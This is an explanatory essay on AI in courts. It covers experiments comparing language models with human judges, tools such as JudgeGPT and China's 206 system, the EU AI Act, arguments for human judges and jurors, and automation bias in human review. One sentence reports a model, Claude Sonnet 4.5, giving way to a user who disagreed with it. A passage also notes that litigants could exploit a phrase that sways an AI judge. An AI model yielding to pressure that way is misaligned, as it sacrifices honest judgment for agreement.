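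The results do not necessarily show that the human judges were biased and the models were not. In the war crimes case, the sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so nationality may have influenced the judges as well as remorse. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons, and it is hard for a losing party to challenge an unstated reason.

Departing from a rule can also do measurable harm. New York judges were supposed to base bail only on the risk that a defendant would flee. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that a program predicting this risk could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. According to Posner and Saran, the judges did worse than the program partly because many also considered how serious the crime was and whether the public was in danger.

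Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, though, and the law may rely on judges to notice when a rule produces an unjust result. In 2019, after Klerman and Spamann's experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damages cap for violating the right to a jury trial. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps. The judges who avoided the cap may have shared the concerns behind those rulings, but the Kansas court gave a constitutional reason that others could examine. Sympathy can also be legally relevant. Posner and Saran point out that a judge might take the defendant's later remorse as a sign that he had lacked the guilty state of mind the crime required.

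Posner and Saran think the models were probably the worse judges, because GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as a group of 91 law students had, and few people would want students as judges. This argument is weak, because students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm even if they are worse at most of a judge's work. The students also seem to have reasoned differently from GPT-4o, since 63% of them discussed policy in their explanations and GPT-4o never did.

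The models' formalism may come from judges' own writing. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that AI learns the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out some of what influences judges' decisions.

Better experiments could help distinguish bias from good judgment. Researchers could vary remorse and nationality separately and see which changes judges' decisions. They could ask other judges, who do not know the results, which of these facts ought to count and which they would defend relying on in a published opinion. Giving the same judges similar cases months apart would show whether their departures from the rules follow any principle. Researchers could also track whether higher courts or legislatures later adopt the exceptions judges make in real cases, although those institutions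 may share the judges' biases.

The average of judges' sentences is an imperfect standard for a model, because averaging can hide one judge's insight as easily as another's prejudice, and it keeps any bias that most judges share. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model it tested came closer to this average than the judges themselves did, and suggests that models can sentence more accurately, but closeness to the average does not establish that.

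A model can also pass a test for bias by ignoring every personal circumstance, so researchers need cases in which the law allows discretion. The South Dakota versions came close to this, and GPT-5 applied the law of the parties' home state in all 100 runs. The model could have applied a flexible standard correctly or treated it as a fixed rule. Adding facts that give lawyers a strong reason to choose the other state's law would show which it did.

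## What courts let AI do

In those experiments, models decided whole cases. Real courts mostly use AI for the work around a decision, such as typing up hearings, searching documents and drafting text. Some of these tasks have nothing to do with deciding whom to believe, but others come quite close to it.

### Transcripts, summaries and drafts

A court can use software to transcribe a witness's recorded testimony and search the transcript for a particular moment, such as when she mentioned a bang. Neither task requires judging whether her account is accurate. But if the software left out a "not", appeal judges relying on the transcript would read something different from what she said.

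Using AI to summarize the witness's testimony comes closer to judging her, because the software has to select what to leave out. A summary that mentions the red light but omits that she "heard a bang and turned round" would make her seem much more reliable than she is.

Some judges also use AI to prepare their own words. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes American federal judges trying it for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. A procedural history has little bearing on credibility, but the judge's questions to the driver affect what the court learns about her. In Germany, IBM is working with regional courts on systems that range from case management to drafting judgments, according to Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*

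### What American federal judges report

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. Respondents used research tools built for lawyers more than general chatbots.

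Thirty percent used AI for legal research, and 15.5% used it to review documents. Five judges said they used it to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make them. The questionnaire did not define "decision", so the term might cover choosing a hearing date as well as deciding which of two witnesses to believe.

Fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or unusually worried about it. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, saying they did not use AI in their work after reporting that they used one of the listed tools. Suttle says the main result is that 60% of US judges use AI, but the survey covered only federal judges, and about a third of those who used AI said they used it rarely.

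The judges thought their staff used AI somewhat more than they did themselves, though some admitted they did not know. A third of the judges allowed staff to use it, a fifth prohibited it, and a quarter had no official policy. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a legal memo and then had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. The clerk was only experimenting, but a judge with no policy could read a summary of testimony without knowing that a model wrote it.

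### An experiment with 1,559 judges

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested how AI affects the work of courts in Pakistan, where trial courts have large backlogs and few judges. Working with the country's judicial academy, they built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes and gives the ten best-matching passages to the model. The answer cites them in footnotes, which the judge can open and check.

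About half of Pakistan's trial judges, 1,559, volunteered for the study. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 to receive JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the remaining 182 received only the general course.

The specific course led judges to use JudgeGPT much more. Those who took it sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who had access to the tool but took only the general course.

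Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared resolved cases across districts. Districts with a larger share of judges assigned to the JudgeGPT course in March 2024 resolved more cases that year. In the median district, where the share was about 20%, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

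The gain in resolved cases is surprisingly large. If it all came from the fifth of judges assigned to the course, each must have resolved roughly 30% more cases, though they sent the tool about five prompts a week. The comparison between districts is also weaker than one between randomly assigned judges, because the share of a district's judges assigned to the course depends partly on how many volunteered. Districts with high and low shares had followed similar trends in earlier years, which supports the comparison, but the records cover only one year after the course began.

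They also used a GPT model to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges who received JudgeGPT and the specific course, and in 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. On a sample, two Pakistani lawyers who did not know which opinions were which agreed with the model's ratings 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But the judges had submitted these opinions for their courses, so the opinions may not represent their ordinary work.

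The experiment did not measure whether judges believed the right witnesses. Court records show how a case ended, but not what happened between the parties. Appeals reveal little about this, because a party whose honest witness was disbelieved may see no point in challenging a finding that appeal judges rarely overturn. The appeals in these figures also went to other judges within the trial courts, and reversals by higher courts may take years to appear. A better-written opinion doesn't show that the judge believed the right witness either, since a judge who wrongly believed the driver could still explain that decision clearly.

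To measure the accuracy of fact-finding, researchers could stage a collision and give the witnesses' statements to judges with and without JudgeGPT.

In the chat logs, judges asked JudgeGPT for information in nearly 60% of prompts, mostly for explanations of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, they asked it to write or edit something after apparently deciding what the text should say. In another fifth, they handed over more of the judge's job, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an opinion with little guidance. Those prompts could have included questions about whom to believe, but the categories do not separate questions of evidence from questions of law.

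### Checking evidence in China

Software that checks evidence comes closer to judging credibility. In 2017, Shanghai's courts began developing a system called "206" with the Chinese company iFlytek. It compares a criminal case file with a list of the evidence such a case should contain, and flags missing items, procedural defects and contradictions. At a robbery and murder trial in 2019, it also displayed evidence on courtroom screens when people mentioned it.

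The system mainly checks the file, which includes written records of what witnesses told the police. It does not judge how they testify in court, and it can miss problems in how the police produced the file. If officers questioned two witnesses until their accounts matched, the system would find no contradiction.

Other Chinese courts have software that recommends a sentence based on similar cases, or warns the judge when a draft judgment departs from them. The judge can ignore the warning, but following it may be easier than explaining the departure to a superior.

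China's Supreme People's Court set limits on AI in a December 2022 opinion. AI may assist judges, and so influence nearly everything that leads up to a decision, but it may not decide cases in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. The people involved can also decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

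### AI arbitrators and the "robot judge"

The American Arbitration Association, a private organization that resolves disputes outside court, gives AI a larger role. Its AI arbitrator started with construction disputes in which the parties had agreed to a decision based only on documents. Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the concept is "to let the AI lead". The role of the person overseeing it is to "review and validate the AI's output".

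No witness testifies live in such a case, so the system does not have to judge demeanor, and there is no cross-examination. It may still have to judge credibility, because two contractors can give conflicting written accounts. Parties who choose this service at least know that AI will lead the process. In Quebec, courts recently annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely the work of AI.

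In 2022, the Estonian justice ministry said that the public sector had no project to develop a "robot judge" and had never had the ambition to start one, although Estonia is often cited as the country that replaced judges with AI. The ministry was correcting a 2019 story in *Wired*, repeated in many articles, that it was designing such a judge for claims under €7,000. It was looking at ways to automate procedural steps, including orders for payment, which let a creditor collect a debt that the debtor does not contest and therefore require no testimony.

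### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classifies many of these uses as high-risk, meaning they are legal if they meet certain requirements. The category includes systems that help a court with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or with applying the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in private dispute resolution, so an AI arbitrator in Europe would probably count as high-risk.

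These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, as the National Law Review explains. The new date is December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They were delayed partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready.

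The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of court systems on each side of the line. They correspond to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out in May for public comment. Applied to the traffic case, they would work roughly like this:

| What the court's software does | High-risk? |
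|---|---|
| Transcribes the witnesses' testimony | No |
| Finds where a witness mentioned the bang | No |
| Puts events from the documents in order | No |
| Checks whether the judge's draft overlooks a factual question | No, if it does not suggest an answer |
| Summarizes the key arguments in the transcript | Possibly |
| Suggests how the law applies to the facts | Yes |
| Drafts the judgment and its reasoning | Yes |

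Software that checks a judge's draft loses its exemption if it assesses credibility or determines what happened. A program that told the judge how likely the driver was to be lying would therefore almost certainly be high-risk.

The timeline example seems too generous. The Commission exempts a timeline tool because it organizes material without drawing conclusions, but a guessed time for the collision would imply a conclusion about the light.

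The Act is less clear about a program that alerts a judge to a contradiction between the driver's message and her testimony. None of the Commission's examples matches such a program exactly, but it would probably count as helping to interpret the facts. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that the draft guidelines exclude lawyers' tools, so the same program would fall outside this category if the pedestrian's lawyer used it. The lawyer could then show the judge the contradiction, and the other side could answer it.

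The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, disregard or override their output, and stop them. A recital, which is an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own. Neither provision requires a judge to assess each witness without a machine's help.

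### Lie detectors under the AI Act

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, but it does not ban AI lie detectors in general. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is on the high-risk list, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. That would include a system that checks the driver's face for signs of fear, but not a classifier that analyzes only her transcript. If a judge used that classifier to assess her testimony, it would probably still be high-risk under the Act because it would be helping a court interpret facts.

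Separate entries cover AI "polygraphs or similar tools" used by police and by migration or border authorities, which are also high-risk. The border-control entry, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies only where other laws permit the tools' use. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyzes a traveler's verbal and nonverbal behavior while a border officer asks questions, similar to what iBorderCtrl tested on volunteers.

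The European Commission places police software outside the polygraph category if it transcribes interviews and flags changes in pitch or speaking speed but leaves conclusions about truthfulness to an officer, though it might still count as emotion recognition. But the officer may well treat a flag as a sign of lying, and the evidence for doing so is no better than if the software had displayed the word "lie".

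### Guidance for judges

The judiciary of England and Wales updated its guidance for judges on AI in October 2025. The guidance makes judges personally responsible for what they issue in their names. It accepts AI as a possible aid for summarizing text and administrative work, but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. Judges must also read the underlying documents themselves, because AI cannot replace their direct engagement with the evidence.

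In 2026, David Lammy, the minister responsible for the courts, announced further plans to give AI legal assistants to judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The assistants' tasks would include "research and case analysis". Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing this work influences decisions even if it does not make them, particularly when judges are short of time.

In a contested Crown Court trial, the jury normally decides whom to believe, but an AI assistant used by the judge could influence that decision because the judge first sums up the evidence for the jury. If the assistant's analysis left out a weakness in a witness's account, the judge might leave it out too, and the jurors would not know that AI had played any part.

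Ireland's guidelines caution judges against relying on AI for legal analysis. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references and maintain human oversight when they use it. In the United States, July 2025 interim guidance for federal courts warns against delegating decisions to AI. The proposed Rule 707 would govern the AI evidence parties offer, not the tools judges use.

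UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts in December 2025. They treat AI as an aid to judges, not a replacement, but they do not bind any country.

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, adopted one of the strictest rules. Its policy prohibits the state's lower courts from using AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. The ban on findings covers decisions about which witness to believe, because a judge who accepts the cyclist's testimony and rejects the shopkeeper's has made a finding about the light. A rule that reserved only the final decision for judges could allow a judge to take that finding from a machine and then sign the judgment.

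## Why keep a human judge or jury

Kerala's policy prohibits AI findings altogether, so it would exclude even a system that found facts better than judges do. Richard Niall, Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, takes a similar position in *AI and the Judicial System* (2025). He accepts that AI may one day judge a witness's truthfulness more accurately than a person can, but thinks fact-finding should stay with people "regardless of the capability of AI".

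Many arguments for human judges rest on the prediction that machines will do the job badly. These arguments would be much weaker if a machine proved more accurate than people. Others are reasons for a person to decide even then.

### If machines are worse at finding facts

Some legal scholars argue that a machine cannot do a judge's fact-finding because the work takes social skill. When a woman testifies about what she saw at a bus stop, for example, a judge who notices that a question has confused her can rephrase it or ask what made her look up. These scholars say that courts often learn the facts only through such exchanges, and that a machine cannot take part in them because it processes language without understanding it.

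But suppose a machine asked the woman the right question and correctly concluded from her answer that she had looked up too late. The court would then have the fact it needed, whether or not a philosopher would say the machine understood her. Researchers could test how well machines do this by staging events and having judges and machines question the witnesses. Most lie-detection experiments gave machines finished statements or recordings, so they provide little evidence of how well a machine would ask questions.

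A judge's skill at questioning also matters more where the judge leads the questioning, as in much of continental Europe. In Australia, England and the United States, lawyers ask most of the questions, and Niall describes the judge's job as deciding the dispute the parties present, not investigating it. In a small claim without lawyers, the judge may be the only person who knows what to ask.

Another worry is that one widely used system would repeat its mistakes. Judges make different mistakes, so one judge may believe a witness whom another would wrongly disbelieve. If a system wrongly treats hesitation as a sign of lying, it will do so in every court that uses it, perhaps including the appeal court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each judge gets 20% of cases wrong and a machine gets only 10% wrong. If three judges' errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8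 + 0.2³, or 10.4% of cases. Three copies of the machine that always agree will still be wrong in 10%, which is only slightly better than the panel of judges.

Real judges' errors are related, though. Voting corrects fewer errors when all three judges believe that liars avoid eye contact. A fault in software may also be easier to find than a fault in a judge, because someone can run thousands of cases through the system. One correction then fixes the fault in every court that uses the software. This works only if someone keeps checking the results against independent evidence.

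Niall also thinks that AI cannot yet consider what is unique about a case, because it works from past data and reverts to the average. Stephen Downes raises a similar concern in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), a comment on an article by Zoe McCallum. McCallum argues that AI knows the law thoroughly and does not judge differently at different times of day. Downes agrees that people are more biased than AI, but thinks they can sense many circumstances behind a person's actions, including some they cannot name. If he is right, people should do better than machines on unusual cases, which researchers could also measure.

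All these objections compare machines with human courts, which also have serious faults. People distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance, and judges given the same case often disagree. Niall lists delay, cost and poor access as the most common criticisms of Australian courts, and accepts that the delay and cost are largely due to having people do the work. Delay also makes fact-finding less accurate, since the witnesses to the collision will remember less after two years. If the pedestrian cannot afford to sue, no court will determine what happened.

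### Volokh's test for an AI judge

The law professor Eugene Volokh makes one of the best-known cases for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that courts should evaluate a system by its output, not by whether it reasons as people do. The system would need to do only as well as the average judge it would replace, because human judges are also imperfect.

For questions of law, he proposes that a panel of evaluators, perhaps retired judges, read opinions without knowing which came from a machine. The AI would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the human judges' opinions did. For questions of fact, he proposes giving an AI and several experienced judges the same recorded testimony, documents and forensic summaries. Some witnesses would be lying, some truthful and some mistaken. The organizers would know what had happened, for example because conclusive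 proof emerged later or they had held some evidence back. This test would be much closer to a judge's work than the usual lie-detection experiment.

Volokh would start by using AI as an adviser. If it proved reliable, he would promote it to judge, as a law firm promotes an associate to partner and stops reviewing every draft. He thinks keeping a person in charge has drawbacks, because the person may favor good-looking or charismatic people, lawyers who are friends, or litigants with moving but irrelevant stories. The AI would have to write opinions explaining its decisions. In the United States, making AI a judge would generally require amending federal and state constitutions.

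Volokh acknowledges that the test for facts has a weakness, because cases in which the truth eventually came out may differ from those in which it never does. He asks why this should make anyone trust the machine less than the people who took the same test. One answer is that the machine's accuracy may drop more than people's outside the test conditions. Some lie-detection models have been less accurate on new datasets.

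Volokh's test for law is more doubtful, because a system could pass by arguing well for the wrong result. He expects retired judges to recognize when this happens, since they have spent decades resisting lawyers' tricks, but someone would have to check that they can also resist persuasive arguments from a machine.

His main practical concerns are hacking and litigants who exploit glitches. A phrase that made one judge more likely to believe a witness would be of limited use, but lawyers would pay a great deal for one that worked on a system installed in every court.

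### Someone to answer for the judgment

A person should decide court cases because whoever has the power to take away someone's money, home or liberty should have to answer for using it. A machine cannot answer for it, because it has no office, reputation or conscience to lose. This is one reason to reject the assumption in Volokh's approach that a court's output is what matters.

Niall applies this to written reasons, which he considers a means of holding judges accountable. He thinks a judge who had AI draft a complete judgment would be abdicating a duty. John Kralik, a retired judge, takes a similar view in *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026). He would let judges use AI as a tool but require them to read the key evidence, assess credibility, and write the essential parts of the decision themselves.

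The argument shows that someone must answer for a judgment, but not that the same person must have made it. A court could answer for a faulty AI judge, as a hospital can for a faulty scanner. Human judges are also less accountable than the argument suggests. In England and the United States, people generally cannot sue a judge over a judgment, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings about whom to believe. Juries in those countries usually give no reasons for their verdicts.

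But when several organizations share responsibility, each may blame the others. If an AI judge wrongly disbelieved the pedestrian, the court could blame the software company, and the company could blame the court for setting up the software badly. A judge who heard the witnesses and signed the judgment has nobody else to blame. Accountability is therefore a good reason to require that one named person be able to explain and reverse each judgment, but a weaker reason to require that person to find every fact without help.

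### A hearing before someone who can be moved

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought courts are distinctive because they let people present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favor. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, sees this as a form of respect because it treats people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses what this could mean for AI. If courts owe each party a hearing by someone who can understand her arguments and respond to them, and a machine can only compute, then speaking to a machine does not count as a hearing.

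Some judges emphasize that AI lacks feeling. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, says AI cannot empathize with people's aspirations, failings and follies, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026). Peter Quinlan, an Australian chief justice, had AI turn his favorite poem into lyrics in the styles of Taylor Swift and Nick Cave. *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports that he concluded conscious experience was missing, and that its absence could make law "inhuman".

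This argument confuses being moved to change a decision with being moved to feel something. Language models already change their decisions in response to arguments, sometimes too easily, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to a user who disagreed with it. Nobody knows whether a machine could ever feel anything.

But courts do not require judges to feel anything for the parties. An unemotional judge who listens carefully and responds to each argument has given a proper hearing. The driver could fairly complain if she lost because the pedestrian's limp had upset the judge. The case for emotion is stronger in sentencing, where judges may show mercy, a value that Niall says cannot be quantified.

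Niall also cites Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, who suggested in 2025 that a machine probably cannot be the "independent and impartial tribunal" required by the European Convention on Human Rights, because machines cannot have human emotions and are a function of their training. A lack of emotion would not obviously make a tribunal less impartial, but the point about training is more serious. If the government chose or trained the AI judge, a citizen suing the government could reasonably doubt its independence, however accurate it had been in tests.

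### The real reasons

A losing party needs to know why she lost so that she can accept the decision or challenge it. Published reasons help her only if they actually led to the decision, and an AI may write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its result.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes a related objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Even if an AI system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, he argues, it would do so from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Its opinion might cite the driver's message to her manager when the result depended on how earlier judgments were worded.

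Cox (2026) replies that human judges cannot give the kind of explanation people demand of machines either, so this demand is no argument for human judges. The war crimes experiment supports Cox, because none of the judges mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them. Downes's defense of human judgment raises the same difficulty, because a judge cannot write down circumstances she senses but cannot name.

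Niall's partial answer is that many judges work out what they think by writing, so deciding a case and explaining it are often the same process. A judge who believes the driver may find, while drafting, that she cannot explain away the message, and change her mind. Reasons written this way partly reflect how the judge decided, even if they leave out other influences.

A court can also test a machine's reasons by rerunning the case without the message. If the result does not change, either the message did not matter or the other evidence was enough on its own, and further runs could help show which.

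### What a jury adds

In *AI is showing up in court cases*, the political theorist Sonali Chakravarti makes a moral argument for juries. Convicting people means sometimes punishing an innocent person, and somebody must take responsibility for that risk. Machines cannot take moral responsibility, so people must make the decision. She contrasts this with the 2026 film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge puts the chance that a man murdered his wife at 97.5%, and he has to bring it down to 92% to avoid execution. In her view, jurors cannot simply compare their doubt with a number. They have to discuss whether the doubt calls for more deliberation or means that the evidence is not good enough.

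Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the reasonable doubt standard to medieval Christians' fear of making a judgment that belonged to God. Whitman suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort" by spreading responsibility among twelve people.

But spreading responsibility can also make it easier to ignore, since each juror can reflect that eleven others agreed. Juries don't always have to be unanimous, either. English juries can sometimes convict by ten votes to two. A harder problem is that an innocent defendant might well prefer a machine that rarely convicts innocent people to a jury that does so more often but feels the weight of the decision. Chakravarti does not say how many additional wrongful convictions would be too many to accept for the sake of human responsibility.

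Juries also have a political purpose. If the government prosecutes people under an unjust law, or to silence its critics, jurors can refuse to convict even when the evidence is strong. In the United States, prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. Replacing jurors with a machine that found facts perfectly and applied the law as written would remove this protection.

Jurors can abuse the same power. In 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, and the men admitted the killing in a magazine interview a few months later. Whether the protection is worth that danger depends on how juries use it, and making a machine more accurate would not settle the question.

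### Whether people think AI judges are fair

Lord Sumption also predicts that people will be less willing to accept a decision against them if it seems to come from a machine. Niall thinks that obedience to court orders depends on respect for the process behind them. If both are right, an accurate AI judge could still be ineffective because people might ignore its orders.

Chen and colleagues tested attitudes to AI judges in two experiments with American participants. In the first, each participant read a story about a man named John, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a short sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The decision-maker was either a person or an algorithm, and was always described as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. When the algorithm held the hearing, John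 spoke to a computer that assessed his credibility and emotions. The second experiment used only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on rating, 2020 (1,710 people) | Effect on rating, 2021 (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

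Algorithms were rated lower than people by 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, but the differences between the stories could be due to chance. A hearing and clear reasoning raised the ratings of both people and algorithms, with no reliable difference in the size of the increase. In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised ratings by about as much as using an algorithm lowered them, so an algorithm that offered both would score about the same as a person who offered neither.

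Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs explained people's preference for a human judge. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. The belief that an algorithm understood John's perspective less well explained 12%, and the belief that he had less opportunity to speak explained only 2%. These estimates rely on strong statistical assumptions. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the public's objection is about performance, and could weaken if people came to believe machines were accurate.

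Adding a human judge may be enough to win public approval, even if the judge does very little. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. The fairness gap disappeared overall when a judge considered an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the judge barely scrutinized it. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

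An earlier abstract of this research, Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), reports that Black participants saw a smaller fairness gap between human and robot courts than White participants did. This may be because they trusted human courts less to begin with.

In other settings, many people prefer an algorithm to a human decision-maker. *Ruled by robots* (2024) describes an online experiment on redistributing money in which over 60% of participants chose the algorithm, though they still rated human decisions more favorably. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) used a game in which players could be penalized for not contributing to a common fund. Players who had seriously broken the rules preferred an algorithm to set the penalty when they did not know how severe it would be. People rated human and algorithmic penalties as similarly fair, except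 when a human judge chose a lighter one, which they rated as fairer. This fits the idea that people value mercy from someone who could have been harsher.

None of this shows how real litigants would behave. Participants in the court experiments rated a stranger's case, and nobody measured whether a losing party would obey the judgment. The two experiments with John also predate ChatGPT, so people who now use AI every day might answer differently.

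### A murder charge, a child's home and an unpaid invoice

The case for a human decision-maker varies with the kind of dispute. In *Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging*, Smith, Howard and Edezhath (2026) propose a way to identify which parts of a court's work high-performing models could do without violating due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. One could also ask which of the arguments above apply to a particular dispute.

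Nearly all the reasons for keeping a human judge or jury apply in a murder trial, where the state is the accuser, the punishment is severe, and the jury can refuse to convict. But the arguments about moral responsibility and checking the state are reasons to keep people involved in convictions, so they would not rule out a system in which an accurate machine could acquit but only a jury could convict. Victims might still find such a system unacceptable, because they also have an interest in a hearing.

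A family judge deciding where a child should live usually sits without a jury, so the arguments about juries do not apply. The hearing is very important because both parents may have to live with the decision and cooperate for years. The judge may also need to talk to a frightened child, and must decide questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a stable school matters more than a closer relationship with one parent. If one parent accuses the other of violence, accuracy is just as important. A mistake either way could harm the child, and a year's delay is a long time for a young child. If a machine proved better at checking the accusation against messages and medical records, there would be a strong case for using it for that and leaving the judge to hear the parents and decide what is best for the child.

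Suppose a builder sues over an unpaid $900 invoice, and the customer says the builder never finished the job. A full hearing could cost more than the claim is worth, so insisting on a human judge may leave the builder with no decision. Niall opposes AI fact-finding in general but thinks AI might someday help with large numbers of low-value claims. He mentions that Singapore's courts have been working with the legal AI company Harvey on small claims, including help for people without lawyers. Volokh suggests trying AI decision-makers in arbitration first.

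The argument about hearings is much weaker if both sides agree to let AI decide, because people can give up a hearing, as they do whenever they settle. But the agreement has to be a real choice. In the experiment's camera story, John had to go to arbitration because the seller's terms required it. A customer who accepts similar terms at an online checkout has not meaningfully chosen an AI judge. It would be fairer to ask both sides after the dispute arises, and to offer a human decision at a similar price and speed. If the AI takes a week and the human court takes two years, people who need the money quickly will have little choice.

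Consent also does not make the decision accurate, and someone would still have to be accountable for errors repeated across thousands of small claims. But many invoice disputes depend on documents, such as a contract or dated photographs of the work. If the builder and the customer remember a conversation differently and nothing else supports either account, a human judge may be no better than a machine at telling who is right. The builder should then lose because he has the burden of proof, and a machine could apply that rule too.

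## Whether human review corrects the machine

Most courts that allow AI to be used in a decision require a person to make or approve it, which researchers call having a human in the loop. The hope is that a judge will keep the machine's correct answers and catch its mistakes. In experiments on lie detection, however, people have generally done worse than a good machine would have done alone.

### What a reviewer has to add

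Suppose a system labels 100 statements as true or false and gets 89 right. Each time a reviewer overturns a label, she either fixes an error or creates one, so her review improves accuracy only if more than half of the labels she overturns were wrong. If she overturned 20 at random, she would expect to fix about two errors and create about 18, and accuracy would fall from 89% to about 73%.

A judge reviewing the system's output will do better if she has information the system lacks. A classifier that has only the transcript might flag a witness for hesitating over a word, while a judge who heard the testimony knows that the witness was speaking in his second language. A judge who only rereads the transcript doesn't have this advantage.

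A reviewer also needs time and the skill to spot errors that look like good work. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes reading the cases cited by legal research tools and finding that they often did not support the tools' reasonable-sounding text.

Finally, she must be free in practice to disagree. A judge who rejects a machine's warning and turns out to be wrong bears the blame alone. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that an algorithm's lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a decision that went badly if the algorithm had recommended it.

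A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that adding AI tends to help on tasks where people already outperform it. Where the AI is better, people and AI together tend to do worse than the AI alone. The AI could easily be better at judging honesty from a short text, because people are so bad at it.

### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, long predates LLMs. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) cites a 1999 experiment on legal problems in which 79% of participants agreed with a computer system's incorrect advice.

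People may check AI output more carefully after seeing it make mistakes. In a survey of 380 law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. If people learn to check this way, those who use a tool that is nearly always right will get little practice.

An error in an AI summary might also change what a judge remembers, and a judge who remembered the error as testimony would not know to correct it. In *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, Xie (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 275 mock jurors discussed an alleged sexual assault with two computer-controlled jurors that introduced false details. Some participants later remembered false details as trial evidence, although the effect on their judgments of guilt and credibility was less clear.

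The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing those systems stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may help, but it doesn't give a judge more time or information.

### Two withdrawn orders

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. A ruling by Julien Neals, in New Jersey, in a securities case included invented quotations and wrong descriptions of earlier decisions. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

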